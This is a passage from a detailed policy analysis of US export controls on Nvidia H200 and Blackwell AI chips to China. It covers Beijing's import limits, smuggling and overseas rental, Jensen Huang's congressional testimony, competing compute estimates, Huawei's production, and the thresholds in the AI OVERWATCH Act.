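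Nvidia could also afford to leave the Chinese market. Its revenue rose 20 percent to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centers. On December 1 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply and that new export controls had not changed the company's growth plans, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

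The write-down also weakens the objection that selling H200s to China would take capacity from American buyers, since Nvidia evidently had some chips in stock that it could not sell at full value anywhere.

Nvidia's forecast excludes only data center revenue from China. The company can still sell Chinese customers gaming cards and other products that are too weak to need a license.

In closed-door testimony to House committees on December 1, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang described how the government arrived at its 25 percent share. Huang said Trump first proposed 50 percent, according to the transcript the House released three days later. Huang thought this was too high and offered 15 percent, then accepted 25 percent when Trump settled on it. He said it would have been very difficult to make a profit at 50 percent.

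Huang also called the charge a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology," but the administration defends it as an import duty, not a license fee. His description does not determine the charge's legal status, though a challenger could quote it.

### Beijing's restrictions

The Chinese government first blocked H200 imports, although Chinese companies had placed or planned large orders. By August, officials were approving deliveries case by case, and Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received the first ones, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

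Beijing made most of the American licenses hard to use by requiring each company to keep most of its licensed chips outside mainland China. James puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, which does not match the 75,000 that BIS approved for Alibaba or the 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

This condition conflicts with the January rule's presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries, so a buyer could not install the chips in Malaysia, for example. American export regulations treat Hong Kong as part of China, which left Hong Kong and Macau as the only places outside the mainland where Washington would review sales case by case.

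Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Several companies with allowances of that size would need several times as much. A Chinese company could therefore have both governments' permission to buy H200s but nowhere to run most of them.

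Analysts disagree about what Beijing wanted. One interpretation is that it was protecting Chinese chipmakers. The Congressional Research Service describes a longstanding Chinese policy of technological self-reliance, under which the government restricts foreign companies' access to a market as Chinese companies become able to supply it. Keeping H200s off the mainland reserves the largest part of the market for Chinese chips while letting Chinese AI developers use some American ones. There were also reports that Beijing would require H200 buyers to purchase Chinese chips. Such a rule would leave little doubt that it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

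Beijing may instead have been bargaining. The Congressional Research Service also notes that China has long tried to negotiate over American export controls. The US had offered the H200 after China refused the H20, so Beijing might have hoped that refusing the H200 would bring an offer of Blackwell chips.

Protection explains the events of 2026 better than bargaining does. A government that was only bargaining would have had little reason to require import permits with a rule about where the chips must stay. But small deliveries to the companies that most needed computing power would have served both aims.

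If Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips, it had not succeeded by December. The meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 had not visibly loosened the American rules. Nvidia still could not sell China its Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin generation, and the November rule on remote access had tightened the controls. The talks may have contributed to Beijing's partial opening in August, but pressure from Chinese companies short of computing power could explain it equally well.

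### Smuggling and overseas rental

Chinese companies can also get American computing power without an H200 license. One way is smuggling. A buyer in a country such as Singapore orders servers that contain the chips, and the buyer or a later owner sends them on to China. The first sale may be legal, but the onward shipment is a reexport, which needs its own license.

Chinese developers can also rent chips that stay abroad. A developer in Beijing, for example, can send its data and instructions over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, which trains the model and sends back the result. Until the November 2026 rule, this generally required no license.

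Both methods could give Chinese companies better chips than the H200. Before November, companies based in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand generally did not need a license to buy Blackwell chips, unless their parent company was in China or another embargoed country. A Chinese developer could rent those chips without paying the 25 percent or asking Beijing for an import permit. This probably made licensed H200s less attractive, though the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest many Chinese companies wanted them anyway.

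Politicians often speak of smuggling and rental together. When the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on December 3, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" as ways to evade or violate the controls. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But while anyone who moved controlled chips to China without a license broke the rules, a data center that rented out the same chips before November probably did not.

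The licensed trade may carry a smuggling risk too. The House committee said Nvidia's own applications listed possible smuggling fronts among the companies that would help with its sales. It named three that appeared on several applications: Maginfra of Beijing, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. The committee relied on public reports that had raised questions about the companies. Those reports give BIS a reason to investigate the companies but do not show that they smuggled anything.

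### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Most of the questions to Jensen Huang in December concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It is undisputed that Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed, that the US government opened an investigation into the company, and that Huang had an undisclosed affair with Alice Huang, who used to run it. Jensen Huang testified that the affair lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News.

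Huang also conceded to the House committees on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the controls, as Dent (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. Before the Senate hearing, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to China and that Megaspeed was not diverting them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China* (2026) describes this as apparently contradicting his House testimony. Both statements about Nvidia can be true, since a chip that Nvidia sold legally in Singapore may reach China through someone else.

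He took much the same position in the Senate. He said chips sometimes end up in Chinese hands inside computers, but he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send them to China. It is hard to see how he could be so sure. If Nvidia did not send the chips, a customer or a later owner did, and Nvidia has limited means of tracking a server after it changes hands.

The more serious claims remain allegations, which Jensen Huang's testimony neither proved nor disproved. Critics accuse Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which he said he did not believe. They also accuse Alice Huang of having ties to Chinese intelligence, and Jensen Huang said he had never had any indication of that. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China.

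Whether Nvidia knew about the diversion is also disputed. Huang says it did not, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Those letters could matter a great deal, because US export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and let officials infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A specific warning from Commerce would make it much harder for Nvidia to plead ignorance of anything that happened afterward.

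At the hearing Warren cited Trump's statement that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by anyone. She asked Huang whether federal officials had ever questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he answered, adding that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. Investigators may have spoken to other people at Nvidia, but if they had not questioned its chief executive or sought his records, the government's lack of evidence is weak support for the idea that no one broke the law.

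Commerce Secretary Lutnick is due to testify to the same committee on December 17, and senators have authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear. He could say under oath what his department told Nvidia and when.

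## Whether selling H200s to China helps or harms the United States

Too few H200s reached China in 2026 to show what large sales would do, so both sides of the argument rely on forecasts. Supporters of the sales expect them to keep Chinese AI developers dependent on American technology and to take business from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Opponents expect them to ease a shortage of computing power that holds Chinese developers back.

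### The case for selling

David Sacks backed the policy as White House AI and crypto czar. In Khawam's summary, Sacks holds that the United States is better off when Chinese AI runs on American chips than when strict controls push China to build its own. By this account, he also believes controls had helped Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival Cambricon win customers from American companies. He had made the same case for the weaker H20, arguing in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) that renewed sales would make it harder for Huawei to gain a larger share of the world market.

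One argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that it keeps developers there reliant on CUDA, the Nvidia software tools used to program the chips. A company that switches to Huawei has to adapt its code and retrain its engineers. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode on the H20 dispute, lists this reliance among the reasons for selling, along with the smaller market that sales would leave for Huawei and for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The White House and Nvidia's Jensen Huang say this dependence keeps China from overtaking the United States in chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*.

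Sales also bring in money that American companies can spend on research. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales to China could generate $10 billion in revenue a year, Asianet Newsable reports.

Some supporters of the sales define success as market share. Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* argues that America wins the AI race "through global market dominance." It cites Sacks's estimates that American chips are one to two years ahead of China's and American generative AI is about six months ahead. If market share is the aim, selling a generation-old chip gains a customer and gives up little.

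### The case against selling

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that selling H200s to China was a "wrong path," according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). He testified on January 14, 2026, the day after BIS announced the January rule. The White House's top technology adviser defended the sales separately, in the administration's first public testimony on the new policy.

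The written testimony *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026) tries to refute three "myths." One is that China's chip industry is only "nanoseconds" behind, a word Huang had used about China's position in AI. Pottinger accepts that China has excellent engineers, ample data and cheap electricity, but says it lacks enough advanced chips, a shortage he calls the "central bottleneck" preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI.

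As evidence, he cited Chinese scientists who had spoken at Tsinghua University in Beijing four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of producing the world's leading AI company within five years, because of the gap in computing power. Tang Jie of the AI developer Zhipu said the gap "might even be widening," and Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck. All three work for companies that want more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for getting strong results from limited hardware, has made the same complaint in its technical papers, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

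The second myth Pottinger describes is that China would become "addicted" to American chips. He quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who said that China would remain determined to innovate independently even if it imported Nvidia chips, and that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better." The third myth is that America has already lost. Pottinger would rather let China spend hundreds of billions of dollars reinventing what American companies already have.

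At the same hearing, Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, told the committee that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, a statement he then said he had copied word for word from the Trump administration.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as Khawam reports. In February 2026 he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Elizabeth Warren, who announced afterward that she would introduce a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The comparison is poor because China already makes AI chips, though weaker ones, and uses them mostly for ordinary business. Amodei also has a commercial interest in blocking the sales, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would benefit from H200s and needs computing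 power while chips are scarce. Nvidia has at least as large an interest in allowing them, so neither Amodei's view nor Nvidia's should count for much without the evidence behind it.

McGuire objects to what the January rule could lead to. The rule caps China's purchases of an older chip at half of American sales. McGuire calculates that applying the same cap to Blackwell chips a year later could let China buy 2.5 million GB300s, one of the strongest chips in that generation, and increase the computing power it installs in 2027 more than tenfold.

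### The estimate of 900,000 chips

Opponents often say that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what its own factories would make in 2026. The figure comes from Egan and Sanders at the Center for a New American Security, known as CNAS. An H200-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same TPP as one H200. Their calculation rests on these assumptions:

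1. Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. Two million of them were H200s, since customers began to deploy the H200 only in the second quarter of 2024.
2. AMD had sold enough MI325X chips to equal 97,000 H200s.
3. American users bought 85 percent of both. In early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and other countries except China had 11.5 percent. Egan and Sanders assume that chip sales divided the same way.
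4. The administration will license only these two chips.
5. American purchases of both chips have almost stopped, so the ceiling will barely rise.

This gives:

**(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 85% × 50% ≈ 890,000**

The first and third assumptions seem weakest. A country's share of all AI chips may not match its share of H200s, and the split between H100s and H200s is inferred from dates. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 787,000 to one million H200s, which suggests that the total is about right. Egan and Sanders estimate that the ceiling would be 2.3 million if the administration also licensed H100s and AMD's other eligible chips.

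AMD's part of the estimated limit comes to about 41,000 H200-equivalents, but by May 2026 BIS had approved roughly 300,000 AMD chips. Either AMD had sold far more of these chips in the United States than Epoch AI estimated, or BIS licensed more than AMD could ship under the limit.

Egan and Sanders estimate China's own output in 2026 by averaging two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips because it thought Huawei would use all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China could get and still run short. Bloomberg expected 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D, which Egan and Sanders treat as equal to an H100. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so an H100-equivalent is the same as an H200-equivalent. The figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* make a 910C worth about 0.77 of an H100. On that basis, the first forecast comes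 to about 230,000 H100-equivalents and the second to about 560,000. Their average is 395,000, close to the 390,000 that Egan and Sanders report.

They warned that the true figure could be much higher if China found more memory, and newer evidence suggests that it did. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. That changes the comparison a good deal:

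| Source | Allowed sales (H200-equivalents) | Chinese output in 2026 | Sales ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 890,000 | 390,000 | 2.3 |
| McGuire | 1,000,000 | About 400,000, implied | 2.5 |
| IFP | Up to 1,000,000 | About 250,000, implied | 4 |
| CNAS ceiling with Epoch AI output | 890,000 | 880,000, Huawei only | 1.0 |

The claim that China could buy twice its own output is therefore out of date. Purchases up to the ceiling would roughly equal Huawei's output for the year and fall short of total Chinese production, which includes Cambricon and others. The comparison is much the same when measured by total memory bandwidth instead of computing power. Doubling the supply would still be a large gain for Chinese developers.

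The computing power added by the sales would also be small next to American supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's output. If China added 890,000 H200-equivalents to Huawei's chips, Nvidia's production would still be about 13 times the total. Opponents can fairly argue that the sales would halve the ratio, while supporters can fairly argue that the United States would keep a very large lead.

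Actual sales were far below the ceiling. According to IFP, Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at $27,000 each. At that price, Nvidia's sales to China in the quarter that ended in July came to fewer than 36,000 chips, or 4 percent of the ceiling. In December 2025, McGuire considered a scenario in which China received three million H200s in 2026, more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. The January rule later made a number that large impossible for H200s.

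The size of each buyer's allotment also matters, because training a leading model takes many chips in one place. McGuire feared that four Chinese companies would each get 750,000 H200s and build a data center nearly three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Colossus, then the largest data center in operation, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. In March 2026 the administration was considering a limit of 75,000 chips per company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). BIS approved 75,000 for Alibaba, a little over a quarter of Colossus's total, and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

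### How much China can make for itself

Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei does not mean that China has solved its supply problem. The chips depend on memory from several sources, and some of those are running out:

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
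| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stock in 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of smuggled HBM is speculative, because it infers the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

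Chinese memory makers are expanding slowly. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, though Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would not reach about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output, until 2028. The processors are less of a problem, since SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

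H200s would be worth more to China in 2027 than in 2026, because the foreign memory will be gone and the November rule will have made it harder to rent American chips abroad.

Huawei's individual chips are also well behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei made the 950 with smaller dies than the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks this is because SMIC's process produces too many defects on large ones. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage at about 7 times in 2026 and 17.5 times in 2027, comparing each company's best chip at the lowest precision.

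In September 2026, Huawei said the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early, but conceded that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). McGuire had expected the 960, then due at the end of 2027, to be the first Huawei chip better than the H200. The new schedule would move its arrival to early 2027, though an early launch doesn't help much if Huawei can't make enough chips.

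Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their official specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest nearly 80 percent. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The gap with Nvidia is narrower in inference, where memory speed matters more. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek's founder now considers about four Ascend chips equal to one Blackwell.

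### Whether American chips have slowed China's chipmakers

The record offers little support for Sacks's theory that China will put less effort into its own chips when it can buy American ones. Pottinger cites an estimate that the Chinese government has put $145 billion into semiconductors since 2014. For most of the years before October 2022, Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's best AI chips, and Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. Beijing still funded a domestic industry during that time, and in December 2025, the month Trump offered the H200, it set aside nearly $70 billion more.

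The H20 is a closer test, and its legal sale in large numbers did not stop Huawei from expanding. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban. Huawei began making the 910B and the 910C in early 2024, while those sales were under way, and ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million of the two chips in China's supply.

Huawei has had more orders than it can fill, so if a customer buys from Nvidia instead, Huawei can sell the same chips to another buyer. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* therefore argues that American sales would add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese production. It also predicts that Beijing will use purchasing rules to protect demand for Chinese chips, whatever the United States does.

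Some evidence also supports allowing sales. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that American controls coincided with faster chip production in China, and that scarcity probably encouraged Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) says that in June 2026 the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year and that Chinese buyers are under pressure to buy up to 80 percent of their chips domestically. Huawei can use that revenue to develop better chips, the outcome Sacks wanted to prevent.

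The theory that selling Nvidia chips to China slows Huawei's progress is strongest for software. Nvidia improved CUDA over many years partly because leading AI developers pushed its chips to their limits and exposed faults. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips now do the same for CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though CANN is still years behind and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Large sales of H200s would probably slow CANN's improvement.

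They could do so only if Beijing let them, and Sacks soon doubted that it would. On December 12, 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, he told Bloomberg, "They're rejecting our chips" (*China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). He thought China wanted semiconductor independence, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Beijing's restrictions during 2026 supported his view. By rationing imports, China could get computing power without becoming dependent on American chips.

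### Income and scarce capacity

The income from H200 sales would add little to Nvidia's research budget. Ten billion dollars a year is about 2 percent of what Nvidia earns at its latest quarterly rate. Before the controls, China supplied 20 to 25 percent of the company's revenue, according to McGuire. AMD, a smaller company, might benefit proportionally more.

Whether sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers depends on when Nvidia made the chips. IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing stock would deprive anyone. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock. Nvidia's August write-down also suggests that selling this stock would not deprive other buyers. However, the price of renting an H200 in the cloud rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during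 2025, so some American companies might have bought the chips at the price offered to China. IFP says BIS would need confidential order data to find out.

Making new H200s uses memory stacks that could also go into Blackwell B200s. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so if the supply of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s delays 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is more than twice as powerful as an H200, IFP calculates that the United States loses 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

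Making H200s for China takes up production capacity that Nvidia could use for other chips. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing's approval and used the capacity for its newer Vera Rubin chips. In mid-March, it said it would resume H200 production.

The memory shortage also weakens the argument about income. At $27,000 each, 100,000 H200s bring in $2.7 billion. Nvidia would earn the same from 75,000 B200s at $36,000 each, and Epoch AI puts the price of the newer B300 at roughly $40,000. So while memory is scarce, making new H200s for China may not increase Nvidia's income. Selling unsold stock does increase it, and new production would too if memory became plentiful.

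### Military use

Pottinger told the committee that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, surveillance and several other military fields. He did not cite a case in which the Chinese military had used H200s. Such a case would have been hard to find in January 2026, because licensed deliveries had not yet begun and most military work of this kind is secret.

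The case rests mainly on how close Chinese companies are to the state. Chinese law requires them to assist the military, and civilian firms win many of the military's AI contracts. Civilian firms do military AI work in the United States too. Egan and Sanders note that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and they expect civilian and military AI to merge further in democracies as well. An American official can reasonably assume that what helps Tencent may eventually help China's armed forces.

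The Chinese military would still have chips if the United States refused licenses. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in about 450,000 H100-equivalents, mostly in 2024 and 2025, and that China has about 900,000 more from its own manufacturers. The Chinese government could direct these chips to many military projects. Sales would help the military mainly by improving the general models it can adapt and by letting it run them more widely without taking chips from civilian users, though nobody has measured how large these gains would be.

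### What Chinese models show about the value of chips

In December 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Their developers used far less hardware than American developers did. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14 percent of what the leading chip designers have produced, and Chinese companies rent more than a third of it abroad. Purchases up to the January rule's ceiling would increase the total by about 30 percent and the computing power inside China by about 50 percent.

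Chinese models are not far behind American ones despite years of export controls. This could mean that chips matter less than Pottinger believes, or that Chinese developers would have caught up if they had had more chips. It is hard to tell which, because rented and smuggled chips meant the controls never fully cut China off. Comparing models also leaves out much of what chips are used for. A developer with few chips may match a rival's model but be unable to run it for as many customers or test as many ideas for the next one.

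### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Much of this dispute is factual, and time may settle it. Memory production in 2027 will show whether Huawei can keep up its output once the foreign stockpile runs out. Nvidia's order books would show whether H200s for China delay American orders. Sacks and Pottinger agree that controls push China to spend heavily on its own chips, but Sacks fears the spending will succeed, while Pottinger thinks it will leave China in second place. The eventual performance of Huawei's chips will help show which of them is right.

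On the evidence so far, the critics are right that China is short of computing power and that American chips would add to its supply, but they have tended to overstate how much. Supporters have a plausible argument about software. They also hope to take business from Huawei, but the Chinese government has shown it will not allow much of that.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Someone who wants American companies to dominate world markets would see a sale to Alibaba as a success in itself. Pottinger and Amodei see it as a loss even at a good price, because they want the widest possible lead in AI over a government they regard as dangerous. Egan and Sanders point out that the American lead would continue to grow if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept tripling each year. That would satisfy someone who wants the United States to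 stay ahead, but not someone who wants China to have as little computing power as possible.

American officials also differ on what China is trying to achieve. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers see AI mainly as a practical tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly any task. If Chan is right, many H200s in China would run fairly ordinary services for businesses and consumers. Lawmakers worried about a race to the most powerful AI might accept that, but those who see China's economic growth as a threat would still object.

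## Which chips the bill would cover and which it would ban

The AI OVERWATCH Act sorts data-center AI chips into two groups. The Commerce Department could license "covered integrated circuits," such as the H200, for sale to China, but only after notifying Congress. It would have to deny every license for "restricted integrated circuits," which include Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The original bill had no restricted group. Lawmakers added a ban on Blackwell chips in January 2026 and shortened the ban in July.

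### Covered chips

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which Brian Mast and six colleagues introduced on December 18, 2025, defines covered chips by their export classification and their speed. A chip needs to meet only one of these conditions:

- BIS lists it under 3A090 or 4A090, the control-list entries for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, or under a related entry. Products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those also count.
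- Its TPP, the measure of its computing power, is 4,800 or more.
- Its TPP is 2,400 or more and its performance density (TPP per square millimeter) is 1.6 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 3.2 or more.
- Its total memory bandwidth is 1,400 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its interconnect bandwidth, the speed of its links to other devices, is 1,100 gigabytes per second or more.
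- Its memory and interconnect bandwidth add up to 1,700 gigabytes per second or more.

The bill would also cover servers and other products that contain a covered chip. It would use the formulas for TPP and density as they stood on December 15, 2025, so BIS could not remove a chip from coverage by changing the formulas.

The three processing conditions use the lower limits of BIS's October 2023 rule, but the bill sets stricter requirements for chips that meet them. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter of a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 2 only had to apply to BIS 25 days before shipping it to China. Under the bill, the same exporter would need a license, and Congress would get notice of the sale first.

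The bandwidth conditions matter more, because they close the gap in the 2023 rule that let Nvidia give the H20 fast memory. The combined limit also stops a designer from reaching both separate limits on the same chip. A chip with 1,390 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth could have only about 300 of link bandwidth, and a chip with the H20's link bandwidth of 900 would have to keep its memory bandwidth below 800.

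The bill excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in data centers." Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second and would otherwise be covered. Because the exclusion depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a chip, gaming cards would remain outside the bill even if a Chinese company used them in a data center. BIS could still require a license for such cards under its own rules.

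*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from sales of less advanced chips in China. That is about 2 percent of the company's revenue. The exclusion would protect any part of those sales that comes from gaming cards.

Later versions also exclude central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. A server CPU does little AI arithmetic but can have many connections to other devices, so the interconnect limit might have covered it by accident.

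### Restricted chips

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which the Republican Jim Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced on April 30, gives exact thresholds for the ban. Mast used the same ones in June, when he proposed adding the bill to the House's version of the defense bill. A restricted chip is a covered chip that also meets one of these conditions:

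- Its TPP is 21,000 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more.
- Its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and it meets any of the three processing conditions for covered chips.

The bill's threshold of 21,000 TPP matches the January rule, which allows case-by-case review only below that level. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents the bill as codifying the administration's own controls. That is accurate for the threshold, but not for how sales above it are treated. The January rule sets a presumption of denial, which officials can set aside for a particular sale and BIS can change at any time, whereas the bill would allow neither.

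The density condition makes it harder to sell a Blackwell chip in pieces. Nvidia builds the B200 from two large dies, which together have a TPP of about 36,000. A chip with one of those dies would have a TPP of about 18,000 and pass the first test. Its density would stay the same because its computing power and area would both be halved. If each die measures about 800 square millimeters, the density is about 22, slightly over the limit.

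The date condition would probably prohibit that chip anyway, as a new product. The condition would mainly stop Nvidia from designing chips to fit the rules, as the company did after October 2022 and again with the H20. If the only limit were a TPP of 21,000, Nvidia could design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,900. The date condition would restrict any new data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even one much weaker than the H200.

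The bill would put into law a cutoff date like the one BIS gave only in its summary of the January rule. But neither the Senate bill nor Mast's amendment defines "first marketed," so Nvidia and BIS could still disagree about whether, for example, an H200 with more memory is a new chip or a new version of an old one.

The date condition also omits the bandwidth limits. If Nvidia launched a successor to the H20 in 2027 with the same computing power and faster memory, the new chip would be covered but not restricted, and Commerce could license it after notifying Congress. Chinese companies could find it useful for running finished models.

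### How four chips fare

The table applies these tests to the two chips that the administration has chosen to sell to China, the H20 and a Blackwell chip. The speeds come from the manufacturers' published figures. The last two densities are based on estimated die areas.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Status under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
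| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 9 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 22 | 8,000 | Restricted |

The H20 meets none of the three processing conditions, though it comes close to the second and third:

1. Its TPP of 2,368 is less than half of 4,800.
2. Its density of 2.9 is above 1.6, but its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 that must go with it.
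3. Its TPP is above 1,600, but its density is below the 3.2 that must go with it.

However, its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, so the bill would cover it. Its memory and link bandwidth total 4,900 gigabytes per second, which is also far above the combined limit.

To escape the bill altogether, Nvidia would have to cut the H20's memory speed by about two thirds, to 1,400 gigabytes per second. That would slow inference most, since memory speed often limits how fast a chip can do it. An H20 with 96 gigabytes of memory can read all of it about 42 times a second. After the cut, it could do so about 15 times a second, and a model that filled the memory would answer any one user about a third as fast.

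Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes the draft as covering processors at least as capable as the H20. That is a fair summary for computing power, but the bill would also cover data-center chips with much slower memory than the H20's.

The bill covers the H200 because its TPP is more than three times 4,800. The chip stays out of the restricted group because its TPP is three quarters of the limit and its density is below 21, though only by about 8 percent. Nvidia began selling it well before 2026, so the date condition does not apply.

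AMD's MI325X is much closer to the ban, with a TPP less than half a percent below 21,000. Its density also depends on which parts of the chip count toward the area. AMD stacks eight computing dies on four larger ones, and the figure of about 9 includes the area of all twelve, as BIS's definition appears to require. If only the eight computing dies counted, the density would be about 23 and AMD could not sell the chip to China at all.

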